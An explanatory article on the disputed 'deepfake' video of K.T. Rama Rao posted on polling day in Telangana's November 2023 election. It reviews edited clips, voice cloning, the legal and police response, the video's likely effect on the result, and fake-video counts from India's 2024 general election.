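# The K.T. Rama Rao "deepfake" video and the Telangana election of November 2023

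## The Telangana campaign and its faked recordings before polling day

On 30 November 2023, while the southern Indian state of Telangana voted for a new assembly, the state unit of the Congress party posted a video on X in which K.T. Rama Rao (KTR), a leader of the ruling party, seemed to ask people to vote for Congress. That morning, Telangana Today's *Desperate Congress resorts to deepfake video on KTR* (2023) attributed the clip to deepfake software. The episode stands out because a major party's official account posted the video during the vote, and because, as Telangana Today's *Deepfake campaign* (2023) reported, KTR's party complained to the Election Commission of India, which runs the country's elections, that Congress was making deepfakes of the ruling party's leaders.

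KTR's party, the Bharat Rashtra Samithi (BRS), had governed Telangana since the state split from Andhra Pradesh in 2014, with K. Chandrasekhar Rao (KCR) as chief minister throughout. KTR, who is KCR's son, was the state's information technology minister and the party's working president, and was defending the seat of Sircilla. KCR's nephew Harish Rao was the health and finance minister. At the previous election in 2018, the party, then called the Telangana Rashtra Samithi (TRS), won 88 of the 119 seats. Congress came second with 19, according to *Telangana polls*, a report on the Hyderabad news site Siasat.com. A. Revanth Reddy, who led Congress in the state by 2023, had lost his own seat of Kodangal in 2018. The Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India nationally, made the 2023 race a three-way contest.

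A deepfake is video, audio or an image in which AI has generated or altered a real person's face, voice or words. A voice clone is synthetic speech that AI produces to sound like a particular person. An edited clip is real footage that someone has cut, spliced or dubbed so that it misleads, which requires no AI. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) calls these cruder fakes "cheapfakes" and judges their risks to be similar. The difference matters to fact-checkers because an edited clip usually has an original, and if they find it, they can show exactly what changed.

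### Edited clips and their originals

A 29-second clip shows KTR at a rally in Kodangal. He says that KCR will become chief minister for a third time, slogans for Congress and Revanth Reddy ring out, and KTR points to someone on his left and jokes, "Is he ours or from Congress?" The Telangana Congress and the Youth Congress both posted the clip. Kumar (2023), writing for the fact-checking outlet Logically Facts, used a reverse image search of screenshots to trace it to a BRS road show on 9 November. The channel T News Telugu had streamed all seven hours of the event. The same moment appears about two hours and thirteen minutes into the stream, with no chanting for Congress. A second channel's stream has no such chanting either, so it is unlikely that one microphone simply missed it. Everything else in the clip is real, including the joke. The dub probably worked so well because the chants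 were placed just before the joke, so KTR seems to be answering them. Kumar could not trace where the chants came from.

The same trick had been used against Congress a little earlier. In a 32-second clip, a crowd appeared to shout "Jai KCR" ("Hail KCR") as Revanth Reddy was about to speak at a Congress meeting. The video's Telugu caption placed the event in the Palamuru region, which helped Gutta (2023) identify it as a meeting at Kollapur on 31 October. Two channels had streamed the meeting, and in both streams the crowd screams in unison but no slogan is audible.

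Cropping can do as much damage as dubbing. In a 16-second clip from late November, Revanth Reddy appears to say that people no longer trust his party's promises, so it should buy each vote with 10,000 rupees and two bottles of liquor. The clip breaks off while he is still talking, which was the first hint. Gutta (2023) extracted keyframes (still images from the video), searched for matches and found the full speech, given at Tungaturthi on 24 November, in a livestream by ABN Telugu. Reddy was describing an emergency meeting that he said KCR had held the evening before, and the words about buying votes were ones he put in KCR's mouth. Remove the sentence that introduces them and an accusation becomes a confession. (The accusation itself was campaign rhetoric, and Reddy's speech is no evidence that the meeting took place.)

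In another clip, which took more work to make, Reddy seems to threaten ordinary voters, saying that if Congress wins, their power supply will stop, their motors will burn and their transformers will blow up. Gutta (2023) noticed several jump cuts, where footage had been cut, and matched the clip to three separate pieces of a speech at Wardhannapeta on 14 November, with about 17 seconds missing between them. In the original, Reddy says he will cut the power supply of KCR, KTR, Harish Rao and KCR's daughter Kavitha.

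Some misleading videos used unedited footage. Rajini KG (2023) found that a video that appeared to show Reddy conceding defeat days before the vote was a real concession from 11 December 2018, recirculated with a false date.

The closest forerunner of the polling-day video came from outside the state. In October 2023, with five states including Telangana about to vote, an eight-second clip showed Prime Minister Narendra Modi telling people to vote for Congress if they wanted their sons and daughters to do well. The clip is a false endorsement, a faked or edited recording in which a politician seems to back a rival. Alphonso (2023), in *Video Of PM Modi Asking People To "Vote For Congress" Is Doctored*, spotted a jump cut, then searched for the Hindi words Modi speaks and found the source, a speech in Bhopal on 27 June. Modi had told supporters to vote for the BJP for the sake of their own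 children, and to vote for Congress if they wanted the Gandhi family to prosper. The editor joined the first half of one sentence to the last words of the other, so every word in the clip is Modi's own.

Edited clips targeted both parties. Congress supporters spread two dance videos in which influencers seemed to call KCR's family "pink thieves", pink being the BRS colour. Gutta (2023), in *Manipulated videos shared as 'Telugu influencers dancing to anti-BRS song'*, found the originals on Instagram, where the dancers perform to a BRS campaign song about pink flags. Of the six Telangana cases above, four hurt Congress and two hurt BRS, but this ratio means little because a single outlet chose which clips to check. A more telling difference is that the party's own accounts posted the fake in the Kodangal case, whereas fact-checkers traced the anti-Congress clips only to social media users.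 Gutta and Parasa (2023) also describe forged newspaper reports, fake letters from politicians and an invented NDTV poll forecast in their survey of the campaign. One analyst they interviewed, V. Sashidhar, blamed the parties' "IT cells", social media teams that he said consist mostly of teenagers and college students.

Some of the campaign's imitation was open satire, made with an actor rather than AI. Congress ran television adverts in which a KCR lookalike addresses a public meeting while a voice in the background mocks him, The News Minute reported.

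### Where AI did appear

The most visible AI material was flattering. In October, pictures of KCR began to circulate under the hashtag #KCROnceAgain, including one of him in black with sunglasses beside an Ambassador car. Dileep (2023), in *Telangana Assembly elections get AI twist*, reported that supporters had made them and that the party's own IT team had not released them. Most only glorified him, but some misrepresented events. Saini (2024), in *How AI Generated Images Took Centre Stage In Telangana Elections*, describes a set in which KCR eats breakfast with schoolchildren, captioned for people who had missed him at the launch of a free breakfast scheme, although he had not attended the launch. AI images of Revanth Reddy and the national Congress leader Rahul Gandhi were still circulating the day before polling. Congress also used AI behind the scenes to predict how candidates and slogans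 would sway voters, according to party sources cited in *How AI helped Congress during Telangana election campaign*.

Voice cloning probably reached far more people. The company iToConnect told Wired that it had delivered 20 million AI calls in Telugu for 15 politicians in the 2023 state elections, some of them in the voice of the then chief minister (*Indian Voters Are Being Bombarded With Millions of Deepfakes. Political Candidates Approve*, 2024). The calls lasted 30 seconds and went out over the two weeks before the polls opened. Some asked for a vote, while others wished the listener a happy birthday or religious holiday. The figure is the firm's own, and it is very large for a state with about 32.6 million registered voters. Cost helps to explain it, because a call from a human call centre costs about four rupees, eight times as much as an AI call. The politicians were clients, so their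 voices were not stolen, but the people who answered often did not know the voice was cloned. Some turned up at party offices, delighted that the candidate had rung them and known their name.

Congress had already used AI in the state's 2018 election campaign. Deccan Chronicle's *Congress uses AI to reach workers in Telangana elections* reported at the time that party workers had received a video message in which Sonia Gandhi, the party's former national president, spoke each worker's name and constituency in a voice customised by AI.

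Evidence for covert, hostile deepfakes is weaker. Shortly before the vote, a political consultant working on the Telangana election told the magazine Outlook Business, "I deployed one last week against our opponent." The consultant added that rival campaigns did the same and that nobody would go public because everyone was implicated. The article, *Deepfake Elections*, did not name the consultant, the party or the clip, so no one can check the admission. It also describes a video, forwarded to hundreds of thousands of Telangana voters, in which a sitting minister urges them to vote against the state government. Outlook Business called it a deepfake without naming the minister or saying how it knew. If the description is right, voters had already received a false endorsement much like the polling-day one. But the video may have been dubbed or spliced, like the clips described above, rather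 than a deepfake. Dayal, Hariharan and colleagues, in *How Voters are Misinformed*, studied all five state elections of late 2023 and found both deepfakes and cheapfakes, with manipulated audio common.

Consultants told Outlook Business that they spread such videos on WhatsApp, where users could not report them as they could on X or Instagram. Control of a group with 250 members from a single rural constituency cost about 5,000 rupees. By the time a video surfaced on a public platform and someone had it removed, it had circulated in hundreds of groups.

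### The leaked phone call

On 22 November the Telangana Congress shared what it presented as a leaked recording of KTR on the phone to BRS workers in Sircilla. The voice tells them to go door to door and not to take the contest for granted. It scolds them for giving publicity to the Congress candidate, K.K. Mahender Reddy, dismisses rumours that KTR will lose, and promises that he will spend at least two days a week in the constituency. Congress leaders mocked the BRS as a party reduced to surviving on phone calls. Siasat.com reported the release in *Telangana polls* but could not verify the recording.

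KTR posted a warning on X on 24 November, which Telangana Today's *KTR issues cautionary alert to BRS cadre against misleading content* (2023) gives in full. He told party workers to expect "many False/Deep Fake Videos" and other propaganda from "Scamgress scammers" over the next few days, and to let no gullible voter fall for them. The post does not mention the phone call. A second Siasat.com report, *‘Scamgress’ propaganda*, states that KTR called the audio false or a deepfake, but it quotes only this general warning from him. It is therefore uncertain whether he ever explicitly denied this particular recording.

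No laboratory or fact-checker is known to have tested the audio, and there is circumstantial evidence both for and against its being genuine. Leaks were common that year. In June Deccan Chronicle counted about half a dozen BRS leaders embarrassed by video or audio clips in a single week, and in August a local BRS figure, Sampath Reddy, admitted that a circulating phone call was his, according to Deccan Chronicle's *BRS leaders team up against Jangaon MLA*. In the Sircilla call, a candidate only nags his staff, and a forger would presumably have invented something more damaging. But the account that released it also posted the dubbed Kodangal clip that month, and a company was cloning politicians' voices in Telugu on a large scale. Comparison with the originals exposed the dubbed and spliced clips, but that method was not available here. Sam Gregory of Witness, a non-profit organisation that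 works on video and human rights, made the general point to Wired that with fake audio alone, often "there is no original to find".

This kind of doubt allows a liar's dividend, which is the advantage a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The term comes from the legal scholars Chesney and Citron, who argued in *Deep Fakes* that the technology helps liars escape accountability for things that really happened. If KTR dismissed a genuine call, he was seeking that advantage, but if the call was fabricated, he was right. A voter in Sircilla could not tell which was true before voting. Deccan Chronicle's *Threat of Deepfake Videos Haunts Politicians* reported that same week that some politicians in trouble were crying "fake video" to escape voters' anger, and that laboratory results would arrive only after the election.

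Schiff and colleagues ran five survey experiments to test whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as misinformation. More than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real scandals involving US politicians, followed by rebuttals that called the stories misinformation. When the reports were written, the rebuttals raised support for the politician more than silence or an apology did. When the reports included video, the rebuttals mostly failed. The experiments did not test audio alone, so they don't settle a case like the Sircilla call, and Telugu voters may respond differently from Americans. The study distinguishes two ways such a claim might help a politician, by making people unsure what is true and by rallying supporters against an enemy. KTR's post has elements of both. The post also covered recordings that did not yet exist, which would be useful to a politician with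 something to hide and equally to one who expected fakes. Within a week, Congress posted the video that made him appear to endorse the party.

KTR held Sircilla with 89,244 votes to Mahender Reddy's 59,557, according to the Election Commission of India's *General Elections to Assembly Constituencies* (2023). Any harm the call did him there was not enough to lose him the seat.

### Earlier fakes on polling day

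Fakes timed to a vote had appeared in Telangana before. On 3 November 2020, the day of a by-election in the constituency of Dubbaka, a clip with the logo of the news channel TV9 falsely reported that the Congress candidate, Cheruku Srinivas Reddy, had joined the TRS. The claim was plausible because he had left the TRS for Congress only the month before, as The News Minute noted. Deccan Chronicle's *Fake video clip of Cong candidate joining TRS on Dubbak poll day* says the clip spread a few hours before polling began. The candidate recorded a denial and went to the police, and TV9 also filed a complaint. Congress demanded arrests before voting ended. According to Telangana Today's *Congress refutes reports of its Dubbak candidate leaving party* (2020), the party suspected Harish Rao and the BJP candidate, Raghunandan Rao, but offered no proof.

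Raghunandan Rao won the seat. A political journalist, Irreddy Srinivas Reddy, later told Gutta and Parasa that the clip had contributed to the Congress defeat, but that was his impression and nobody measured the effect.

Two years later, on the morning of the Munugode by-election, a fake report under a Telugu channel's name claimed that the Congress candidate, Palvai Sravanthi, had met KCR and joined hands with the TRS. The channel disowned the report. Revanth Reddy, one of the Congress leaders who had condemned the Dubbaka clip, blamed the BJP and spoke of a "Dubbaka style campaign", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Fake news on Sravanthi meeting KCR spreads as polling begins*.

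## The video, the complaint and the vote, 29 November to 3 December 2023

The BRS complained to the Election Commission on Wednesday 29 November, and the earliest known report of the KTR video appeared the next morning. It is easy to merge the two, because the party accused Congress of making fakes and the Congress account then posted one. NDTV's *KCR's Party Files Complaint Against Congress Over Leader's "Deepfake" Video* (2023) is an example. NDTV put a headline about a single leader's video on a syndicated story, but the story itself concerns fakes of several leaders and mentions no particular clip. The events ran as follows:

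- 29 November: BRS sends its complaint.
- 30 November, 9:30 am: Telangana Today reports that the Telangana Congress has shared the video on X. The article does not give the hour of the post.
- 30 November, after voting ends: exit polls point to a Congress lead. KTR dismisses them and predicts more than 70 seats for BRS. He adds that the Commission should consider acting against parties that use "false propaganda, lies, and fake videos", according to South First's *Telangana Assembly elections* (2023).
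- 3 December: officials count the votes and Congress wins.

### What the complaint alleged

The complaint went to the Chief Election Commissioner, to Telangana's Chief Electoral Officer and to the head of the state police. BRS cited unnamed "reliable sources" for its claim that the Telangana Congress was making and spreading fake audio and video with AI. It said the targets were KCR, KTR, Harish Rao, Kavitha and other candidates.

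BRS alleged that the fakes already existed and wrote that it expected them to circulate on social media. It asked the authorities to identify and restrain the state Congress and its "various legal, non-legal and invisible handlers". None of the press accounts mentions a sample clip or any other evidence attached to the letter.

*Telangana Assembly election 2023* (Pande, 2023) gives the fullest account of the letter. BRS asked for a prompt and thorough investigation, and argued that the law drew no distinction between deepfakes and other fake content, all of which it called "corrupt practices". By that argument, whether Congress had used AI did not matter, although BRS's publicity was all about deepfakes.

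No further complaint about the KTR video itself is known. On the evening of polling day, South First and Telangana Today still described the Wednesday letter, and neither mentioned a new one. KTR mentioned "fake videos" that evening while attacking exit polls, but he did not say which videos he meant.

### The video and its original

According to Telangana Today, the video on the Congress account, @INCTelangana, was made from a genuine recording, shared by BRS, of KTR talking about Y.S. Sharmila. Sharmila had founded a small party, the YSR Telangana Party, which announced on 3 November that it would stay out of the election and support Congress. In the original, KTR says that Sharmila has withdrawn and has appealed for support for Congress. In the version that Congress posted, he seems to make the appeal himself. Telangana Today did not report his exact words, where he was speaking or how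 long either video was.

The only figure for the video's spread is more than half a million views on the Congress account. It comes from the South China Morning Post article *India’s politics becomes an AI arms race as deepfakes threaten elections*, which appears to date from March 2024 and gives no source or date for the count. Some of those views may therefore have come after the polls closed, or even after the result.

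The video may also have circulated earlier on WhatsApp. The unnamed "sitting minister" in the clip that Outlook Business described before the vote could have been KTR or, just as easily, one of his colleagues. Nothing else connects the two clips.

None of the reports from those days includes a reply from the Telangana Congress. The closest is a polling-day comment by Dinesh Gundu Rao, health minister in the Congress government of neighbouring Karnataka. DT Next's *Telangana Assembly Elections 2023 live* (2023) reports him saying that the BJP was the first to use deepfakes in politics and that parties of all kinds now used them. He was speaking about the Telangana campaign in general and did not mention this video.

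### Deepfake or edited clip?

Two outlets attribute the video to AI, but neither gives any evidence. Telangana Today wrote that Congress had "edited" it "with deepfake software", but did not name the software or anyone who had examined the file. The newspaper was not neutral either. Its article opens by calling Congress desperate, a word that Kavitha had also used of rival parties in a post on X at about the same time, and the only user it names attacked Congress's post. The South China Morning Post called the video AI-generated some months later and may have repeated the label. After the election, the commentator Kuniyillam wrote that a large number of deepfakes had emerged on polling day, but described none of them.

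The label "deepfake" came easily to mind that week because KTR had warned of deepfakes on 24 November, BRS had just complained about them, and a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna had made them national news earlier in the month. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of AI in Indian and Taiwanese politics, reports that people working against disinformation in both places had expected AI to be used mainly for deceptive attacks on candidates, but that only a small subset of the cases it examined clearly fitted that description. The definitions that *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) collects from earlier research typically require AI, so a video that had only been trimmed would not count as a deepfake.

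Telangana Today's own description of the original is the best reason to doubt that Congress needed AI. If KTR did say that Sharmila had appealed for support for Congress, an editor only had to remove the words attributing the appeal to her. To take an invented example, suppose he said, "Sharmila has pulled out, and now she is telling everyone, vote for Congress, because she cannot win." Cutting just before "vote" and just after "Congress" would leave KTR saying "vote for Congress" in his own voice, with his lips matching the sound because he really spoke the words. Both cuts would fall at the ends of the clip, so there would be no jump in the picture to reveal them.

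If he was speaking Telugu, the grammar makes this even easier. A Telugu speaker can repeat someone else's words exactly and then add *ani*, a word that marks a quotation, followed by a verb such as "said". The instruction to vote keeps its original form, and a single cut removes the words after it that attribute it to someone else. Whoever cropped Revanth Reddy's Tungaturthi speech, the case that Gutta exposed, used the same basic method.

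An editor would need AI only if the recording lacked the right words. With a voice clone, the editor could have KTR say "I appeal to you" where he had said "she appeals to you". Someone used voice clones on a larger scale in Madhya Pradesh that autumn. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking outlet, found old footage of the state's two leading politicians with cloned Hindi voices laid over it. In one video the Congress leader Kamal Nath seemed to be planning to end a popular welfare scheme, and in others the BJP chief minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, seemed to doubt his party's chances. New sound on old footage usually doesn't match the speaker's lips, but lip-syncing software can redraw the mouth to fit.

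Comparing the posted video with the full original would probably settle the matter. A fact-checker would line up the two recordings and go through the same passage in each:

- If every word and frame of the posted video appears in the original in one unbroken run, someone trimmed it.
- If the frames match but come from separate passages, someone spliced it.
- If the picture matches but the posted video contains words that the original lacks, someone replaced the sound. The comparison alone could not then tell a voice clone from a human mimic, or from KTR's own words taken from another speech, so an audio specialist would have to examine it.
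- If the picture matches everywhere except around the mouth, lip-syncing software is the likely explanation.

Small differences across the whole frame would mean little, since X compresses the videos that people upload.

No known independent fact-check made this comparison, although NewsMeter's *Has Harish Rao accepted BRS defeat ahead of Telangana election results?* (2023), published on 2 December, examined a viral clip of another minister whom BRS had named in its complaint. Without that comparison, the KTR video is best described as probably an edited clip. Telangana Today had a strong motive to present it as a deepfake, yet its account of the original describes a recording that trimming alone could have turned into a false endorsement. The same article describes the video as showing KTR "in a wrong context", as a trimmed clip would.

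### The law and the official response

Indian election law did not mention deepfakes in November 2023. The Commission had a Model Code of Conduct for parties and candidates during elections, and a system for approving political adverts before they ran. Kuniyillam noted that both extended to social media but that no regulation dealt with generative AI. Under the Model Code, parties are to avoid criticising rivals on the basis of unverified allegations or distortion, which could cover a doctored video however it was made. But the Model Code is not a statute, and the Commission enforces it largely through notices and reprimands. A voluntary code that social media companies had agreed with the Commission for the 2019 general election did not mention deepfakes either. Shortly before the Telangana vote, Outlook Business reported that the Commission had announced no measures against them.

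The term "corrupt practices" in the BRS letter comes from a stronger law, the Representation of the People Act of 1951. Under this Act, candidates, their agents and anyone acting with their consent may not publish a false statement about another candidate's personal character or conduct if they do not believe it to be true and it is likely to damage that candidate's chances. A court can annul an election on this ground. BRS was right that the provision applies equally to a deepfake and a crude edit, but wrong that it covers every kind of fake. The provision would also have been of little use against this video because KTR, the candidate it misrepresented, won his seat in Sircilla, so a court had no defeat to overturn.

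The Act also forbids displaying election material on television or "similar apparatus" during the 48 hours before polls close, a period that includes polling day. The wording is older than social media, and it was unclear whether the ban covered a post on a party's own X account.

Police could also use ordinary criminal law. Lokmat Times reported that police in Madhya Pradesh opened a case over a fake video about the same welfare scheme after the state's Congress party complained. The case was against the owner of a mobile phone number, and the offences included forgery intended to harm someone's reputation and statements likely to cause public mischief.

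There is no known record that the Commission, the police or X acted on the KTR video in Telangana, or that the Commission ruled on the BRS complaint. The Commission was enforcing the Model Code in the state at the time, but slowly. On 24 November 2023 it sent KCR an advisory about a speech he had made 25 days earlier, on 30 October, according to a later notice to him (Election Commission of India, 2024). At that pace, it would have decided on the video on 25 December, three weeks after the count. S.Y. Quraishi, a former head of the Commission, later told the South China Morning Post that the Commission could stop deepfakes only by educating voters.

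### Did the video affect the result?

Congress won 64 of the 119 seats and BRS won 39. Across the state, Congress received 9,235,833 votes and BRS 8,753,956, a gap of 481,877. The half a million views reported for the video do not show how many voters it reached, although the number is close to this gap. One person can account for several views, and people who were outside Telangana or had already voted could also watch. Many followers of a Congress account were presumably going to vote for Congress anyway. The views also exclude any copies on WhatsApp, so the audience could have been larger than half a million.

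Seats decide who governs, so the number of votes that could have changed the outcome is much smaller than the statewide gap. A majority takes 60 seats. Congress won 64, so losing five would have left it one short. BRS came second in the five seats Congress won most narrowly. The margins below come from the Election Commission of India's *List of Successful Candidates*. Each voter who switches from Congress to BRS cuts the margin by two, so BRS would have won a seat if voters numbering just over half the margin had switched.

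| Seat | Congress margin over BRS | Switches needed for BRS to win |
|---|---|---|
| Jukkal | 1,152 | 577 |
| Devarkadra | 1,392 | 697 |
| Bodhan | 3,062 | 1,532 |
| Khanapur | 4,702 | 2,352 |
| Nagarkurnool | 5,248 | 2,625 |
| Total | 15,556 | 7,783 |

Congress could have lost its own majority if 7,783 voters in exactly the right places had switched. It would still have kept power, because its ally, the Communist Party of India, had won one seat, leaving the alliance with 60. To bring the alliance down to 59, another 2,706 voters would have had to switch to the BJP in Kalwakurthy, where it came second, making 10,489 in all. BRS would still have had only 44 seats.

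These totals make the election look closer than it was, because a post on a statewide account could not target only five or six constituencies. If the video moved the same share of voters everywhere, about 1.4% of voters, or roughly 333,000 people across Telangana, would have had to switch for BRS to take Nagarkurnool as well as the four closer seats. Even if each of the half a million views had come from a different Telangana voter who had not yet voted, the video would have had to change the vote of about two in three of them.

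Polls taken before the video appeared had already shown a close race. An ABP News-CVoter poll in October showed Congress one point ahead, while another in early November showed BRS ahead by 40.5% to 39.4%. A pre-election survey by South First and the research firm People's Pulse showed Congress slightly ahead. In the election, Congress won 39.4% of the vote, the same share as in the November poll. BRS won about three points less than in that poll, a difference within the poll's margin of error. The exit polls are less useful as a baseline because some respondents could have already seen the video.

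The wider results also suggest causes that had been at work for much longer than a day. The BRS vote share fell in 98 of the 119 seats compared with 2018, according to The News Minute's *BRS’ losses, Congress’ gains*, and by nine and a half points across the state. Congress won none of the 15 seats in the city of Hyderabad, where X probably has more users than in the villages.

Few voters probably took the video at face value, either. The candidate in the Dubbaka fake had recently changed party, which made that story plausible, but KTR had not, and he had spent weeks campaigning against Congress. The video may have worked better as mockery, or as a way to confuse and discourage BRS supporters, though a supporter who stays at home reduces the party's margin by only one vote, compared with two for one who switches to Congress. There is no known survey of voters about the video, so a small effect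 in a seat as close as Jukkal remains possible.

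## Deepfakes and edited clips in the 2024 general election

By March 2024, newspapers were citing the KTR video as a warning about the national election, in which nearly a billion Indians could vote between 19 April and 1 June. The South China Morning Post gave it as an example of how AI had been used in the recent state elections, and The Hitavada's *Techno Turbulence* (2024) repeated the account on 19 March.

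Most of the predictions were about the number of deepfakes. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, whose company makes authorised deepfakes for politicians, told the South China Morning Post that a 60-second video had once taken his team 15 days. He said anybody could now make a deepfake from a single image in under three minutes, and he feared that people would do so on a large scale during the election. Hafiz Malik, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, worried most about WhatsApp, which Indians trust and which lacks the deepfake detection and alerts of more public platforms. A laboratory at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Jodhpur, which had built a detection tool, expected to process 50,000 to 100,000 deepfakes.

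The election did bring more false endorsements, and party accounts again shared fakes. But most of the fakes that anyone counted involved no AI.

### False endorsements after Telangana

One altered video from the 2024 campaign showed the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi asking people to vote for the BJP. In the original, which he posted on 25 April, Gandhi says that the BJP and its ideological parent, the RSS, are trying to destroy democracy and the constitution, while Congress and its allies are protecting them. The altered version swaps the two sides. It also swaps the names in a later passage, so that Gandhi says Congress, rather than Modi, has made 22 to 25 people billionaires. Logically Facts, in a fact-check published by ThePrint, found the original through a reverse image search and identified the swaps by their timestamps. The fact-check describes rearranged words and doesn't mention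 AI. Gandhi had named both sides in similarly structured sentences, so the editor could make the swaps using only words from his recording.

A clip from the 2025 Delhi state election resembles the Telangana case even more closely. In it, Arvind Kejriwal, Delhi's former chief minister and the leader of the Aam Aadmi Party (AAP), appears to ask people to vote for Congress. Captions said that true AAP supporters would do so to defeat the BJP. The Quint's *No, This Clip Doesn’t Show Kejriwal Asking People to Vote for Congress* traced the clip to a video posted on Kejriwal's Facebook page on 30 January 2017, shortly before an election in Punjab. In the full version, he complains that workers from the RSS and the Akali Dal, a Punjab party, are going door to door telling people to vote only for Congress. The altered clip leaves out his mention of the workers, so the request seems to be his own.

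Telangana Today described the KTR original similarly, as a politician relaying someone else's appeal for Congress. The Kejriwal clip can't prove how anyone made the KTR video, but it shows that a relayed appeal can be turned into a false endorsement. The missing fact-check might also have taken little work, since The Quint's team only had to look through the speaker's own page to check the Kejriwal clip.

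Jacob (2024) mentions two other videos in *2024 Elections Report*, a tally of the fact-checks that BOOM published during the campaign. One was edited to show Modi asking voters to elect Congress and its ally the Samajwadi Party, and resembles the spliced Modi video of October 2023. The other was a cropped video that people passed off as the chief minister of Kerala appealing for Congress votes.

### Two film stars and a home minister

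In mid-April, fake videos appeared in which the Bollywood actors Aamir Khan and Ranveer Singh criticise Modi and ask people to vote for Congress. Here AI did the work. Singh had praised Modi in the original footage, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India’s Elections*, so trimming alone would hardly have produced an attack on him. Both videos end with the Congress symbol and slogan. (Neither actor is a politician, so these are not false endorsements of the KTR kind.)

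*Deepfakes of Bollywood stars spark worries of AI meddling in India election*, a Reuters report by Kalra, Vengattil and Pandya, counted more than half a million views for the two videos in about a week. A post by Sujata Paul, a Congress spokesperson with 16,000 followers, accounted for 438,000 of them. X had marked the video as manipulated media. Paul told Reuters that she had taken the man for a lookalike and did not want to delete the post, but it disappeared within hours of Reuters asking the party for comment. Khan filed a police case in Mumbai against unnamed persons for impersonation and cheating. Two officers said they had stayed up until two in the morning refreshing web pages to check whether the platforms had removed his video. Reuters could not establish who had made either video.

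WIRED went further and called Congress the most prolific sharer of AI clones in the election, with numerous official accounts posting fake celebrity endorsements.

The video with the most serious consequences was an edited clip of a speech by Amit Shah, the home minister and Modi's closest ally. In the original, Shah promised to withdraw what he called unconstitutional quotas for Muslims in Telangana and to give disadvantaged castes and tribes their rights. In the edited version, he seems to promise to abolish the quotas for those castes and tribes in government jobs and universities. Hyderabad police dated the speech to 23 April 2024 and The Hindu to 25 April, but Jacob places it in the 2023 state campaign.

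According to The News Minute's *Telangana Congress functionaries get bail in Amit Shah’s doctored video case*, police said that a member of the state party's social media unit received the clip on WhatsApp and uploaded it to @INCTelangana, the account that had carried the KTR video five months earlier. Four colleagues then allegedly shared it from their own accounts and deleted it after X notified them. By this account, the unit shared an edit that someone else had made. The Indian news agency PTI (2024) reported that the BJP complained to the Election Commission about a "deep fake and morphed video", but New Lines Magazine found that the video was only edited. BRS's supporters had also called the KTR video a deepfake in November 2023, perhaps with as little reason.

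### Why the police moved this time

Delhi Police opened a case on 28 April, and within a week police had arrested at least seven people:

- In Assam, police arrested a man whose X profile described him as a Congress "war room" coordinator.
- In Hyderabad, police arrested the five members of the social media unit. A court granted them bail on 3 May.
- In Delhi, police arrested Arun Reddy, a national coordinator of the party's social media team, on the same day. An unnamed officer accused him of having cropped and edited the video, according to Free Malaysia Today's *India’s Congress social media chief arrested over doctored video* (2024).

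Delhi Police also summoned Revanth Reddy, who was by then chief minister of Telangana. His lawyer replied that he did not operate @INCTelangana, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Revanth did not share Amit Shah's doctored video, says Lawyer*. A national Congress spokesperson denied that Arun Reddy had created or published the clip, and the party in Assam said its member must have shared it in a personal capacity. Revanth Reddy told a rally that Modi was using the police to win elections.

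By contrast, no arrest or case is known to have followed BRS's letter to the head of the Telangana police in November 2023. New law does not explain the difference, because the charges over the Shah video included forgery to harm someone's reputation and making a false statement to affect an election, both already in the penal code when Congress posted the KTR video.

Who complained probably mattered a good deal. A cybercrime centre in Shah's ministry brought the Delhi complaint, and the same ministry oversees Delhi Police. BRS also ran a government in November 2023, but it lost the election four days after writing its letter, and a slow investigation would have continued under a Congress state government. The content mattered too. Police treated a false promise to end caste quotas as a threat to public order and added charges of promoting enmity between groups, which nobody could plausibly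 have brought over KTR seeming to endorse Congress. The police also had a specific clip to investigate, while the BRS letter apparently came with none.

The Hyderabad police arrested the five staff members on a complaint from a BJP official. But the police worked under a Congress state government, so favouritism towards the BJP cannot fully explain the arrests.

### Counting the fakes

BOOM published 258 fact-checks about the election between 1 March and 31 May. Jacob sorted them and found that 12, just under 5%, involved AI: nine voice clones and three other deepfakes. Cropped, morphed or otherwise manipulated material accounted for 53. The largest group, 111, consisted of old or unrelated footage presented as new. Verified BJP accounts shared misleading posts in at least 11 cases, and verified Congress accounts did so in at least six.

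These are shares of what BOOM chose to check, in English, Hindi and Bangla. BOOM could easily have missed a fake that circulated only in Telugu, which is a serious gap for anyone interested in Telangana.

A group of Indian fact-checking organisations set up the Deepfakes Analysis Unit in March 2024. Anyone could forward a suspicious recording to the unit's WhatsApp number. Staff ran the file through several detection tools, and if at least three indicated AI, they passed it to outside forensic experts before publishing a report. In *Year of elections*, the unit's head, Raina, says that it reviewed hundreds of audio and video files, and that during the election it saw fewer deepfakes but more videos with synthetic soundtracks.

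Some of that contrast is a matter of wording. Raina calls a real video with an AI voice laid over it a "cheapfake" if the pictures are untouched, although the usual definition makes it a deepfake. A rate also can't be estimated from the tipline, since people send in only what they already suspect. The tipline probably misses AI more often than it wrongly reports it, because background noise or music makes synthetic speech harder for the tools to recognise.

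Professor Mayank Vatsa said that the laboratory at IIT Jodhpur processed only about 800 to 1,000 deepfakes in three months. Even the higher figure is 2% of the lowest forecast. But the count also depends on who knew of the laboratory and sent it files, and the forecast may have been a bad one. Vatsa suggested that deepfakes in Hindi and other Indian languages took resources that few people had. That may be true of convincing video, but it is hard to reconcile with the millions of cloned-voice messages that one company had already sent to Telugu speakers.

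For *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Kiran Garimella, a researcher at Rutgers University, collected more than a million pieces of content from over 1,000 WhatsApp groups in rural India and examined some 2,000 that were spreading virally. Very few of those were made with generative AI. But the viral items date from August to October 2023, before the Telangana vote, and the volunteers who shared their data lived in three villages in central and northern India. During the general election, Garimella still put the AI share of the content his team had seen at "maybe 1%", according to BusinessWorld's *‘Cheapfakes’, not deepfakes, spread election lies in India*.

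### What private messages could hide

Sceptics of these counts point out that researchers see least of the most important channel, WhatsApp. It had more than 500 million Indian users by 2024, and its encryption prevents even the company from reading messages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that fact-checking labels therefore cannot be attached to these messages and advert libraries cannot record them. Parties have built hierarchies of groups that can carry one message from a state office to villages within hours. WhatsApp has limited forwarding since 2019, but the limit slows true and false messages alike.

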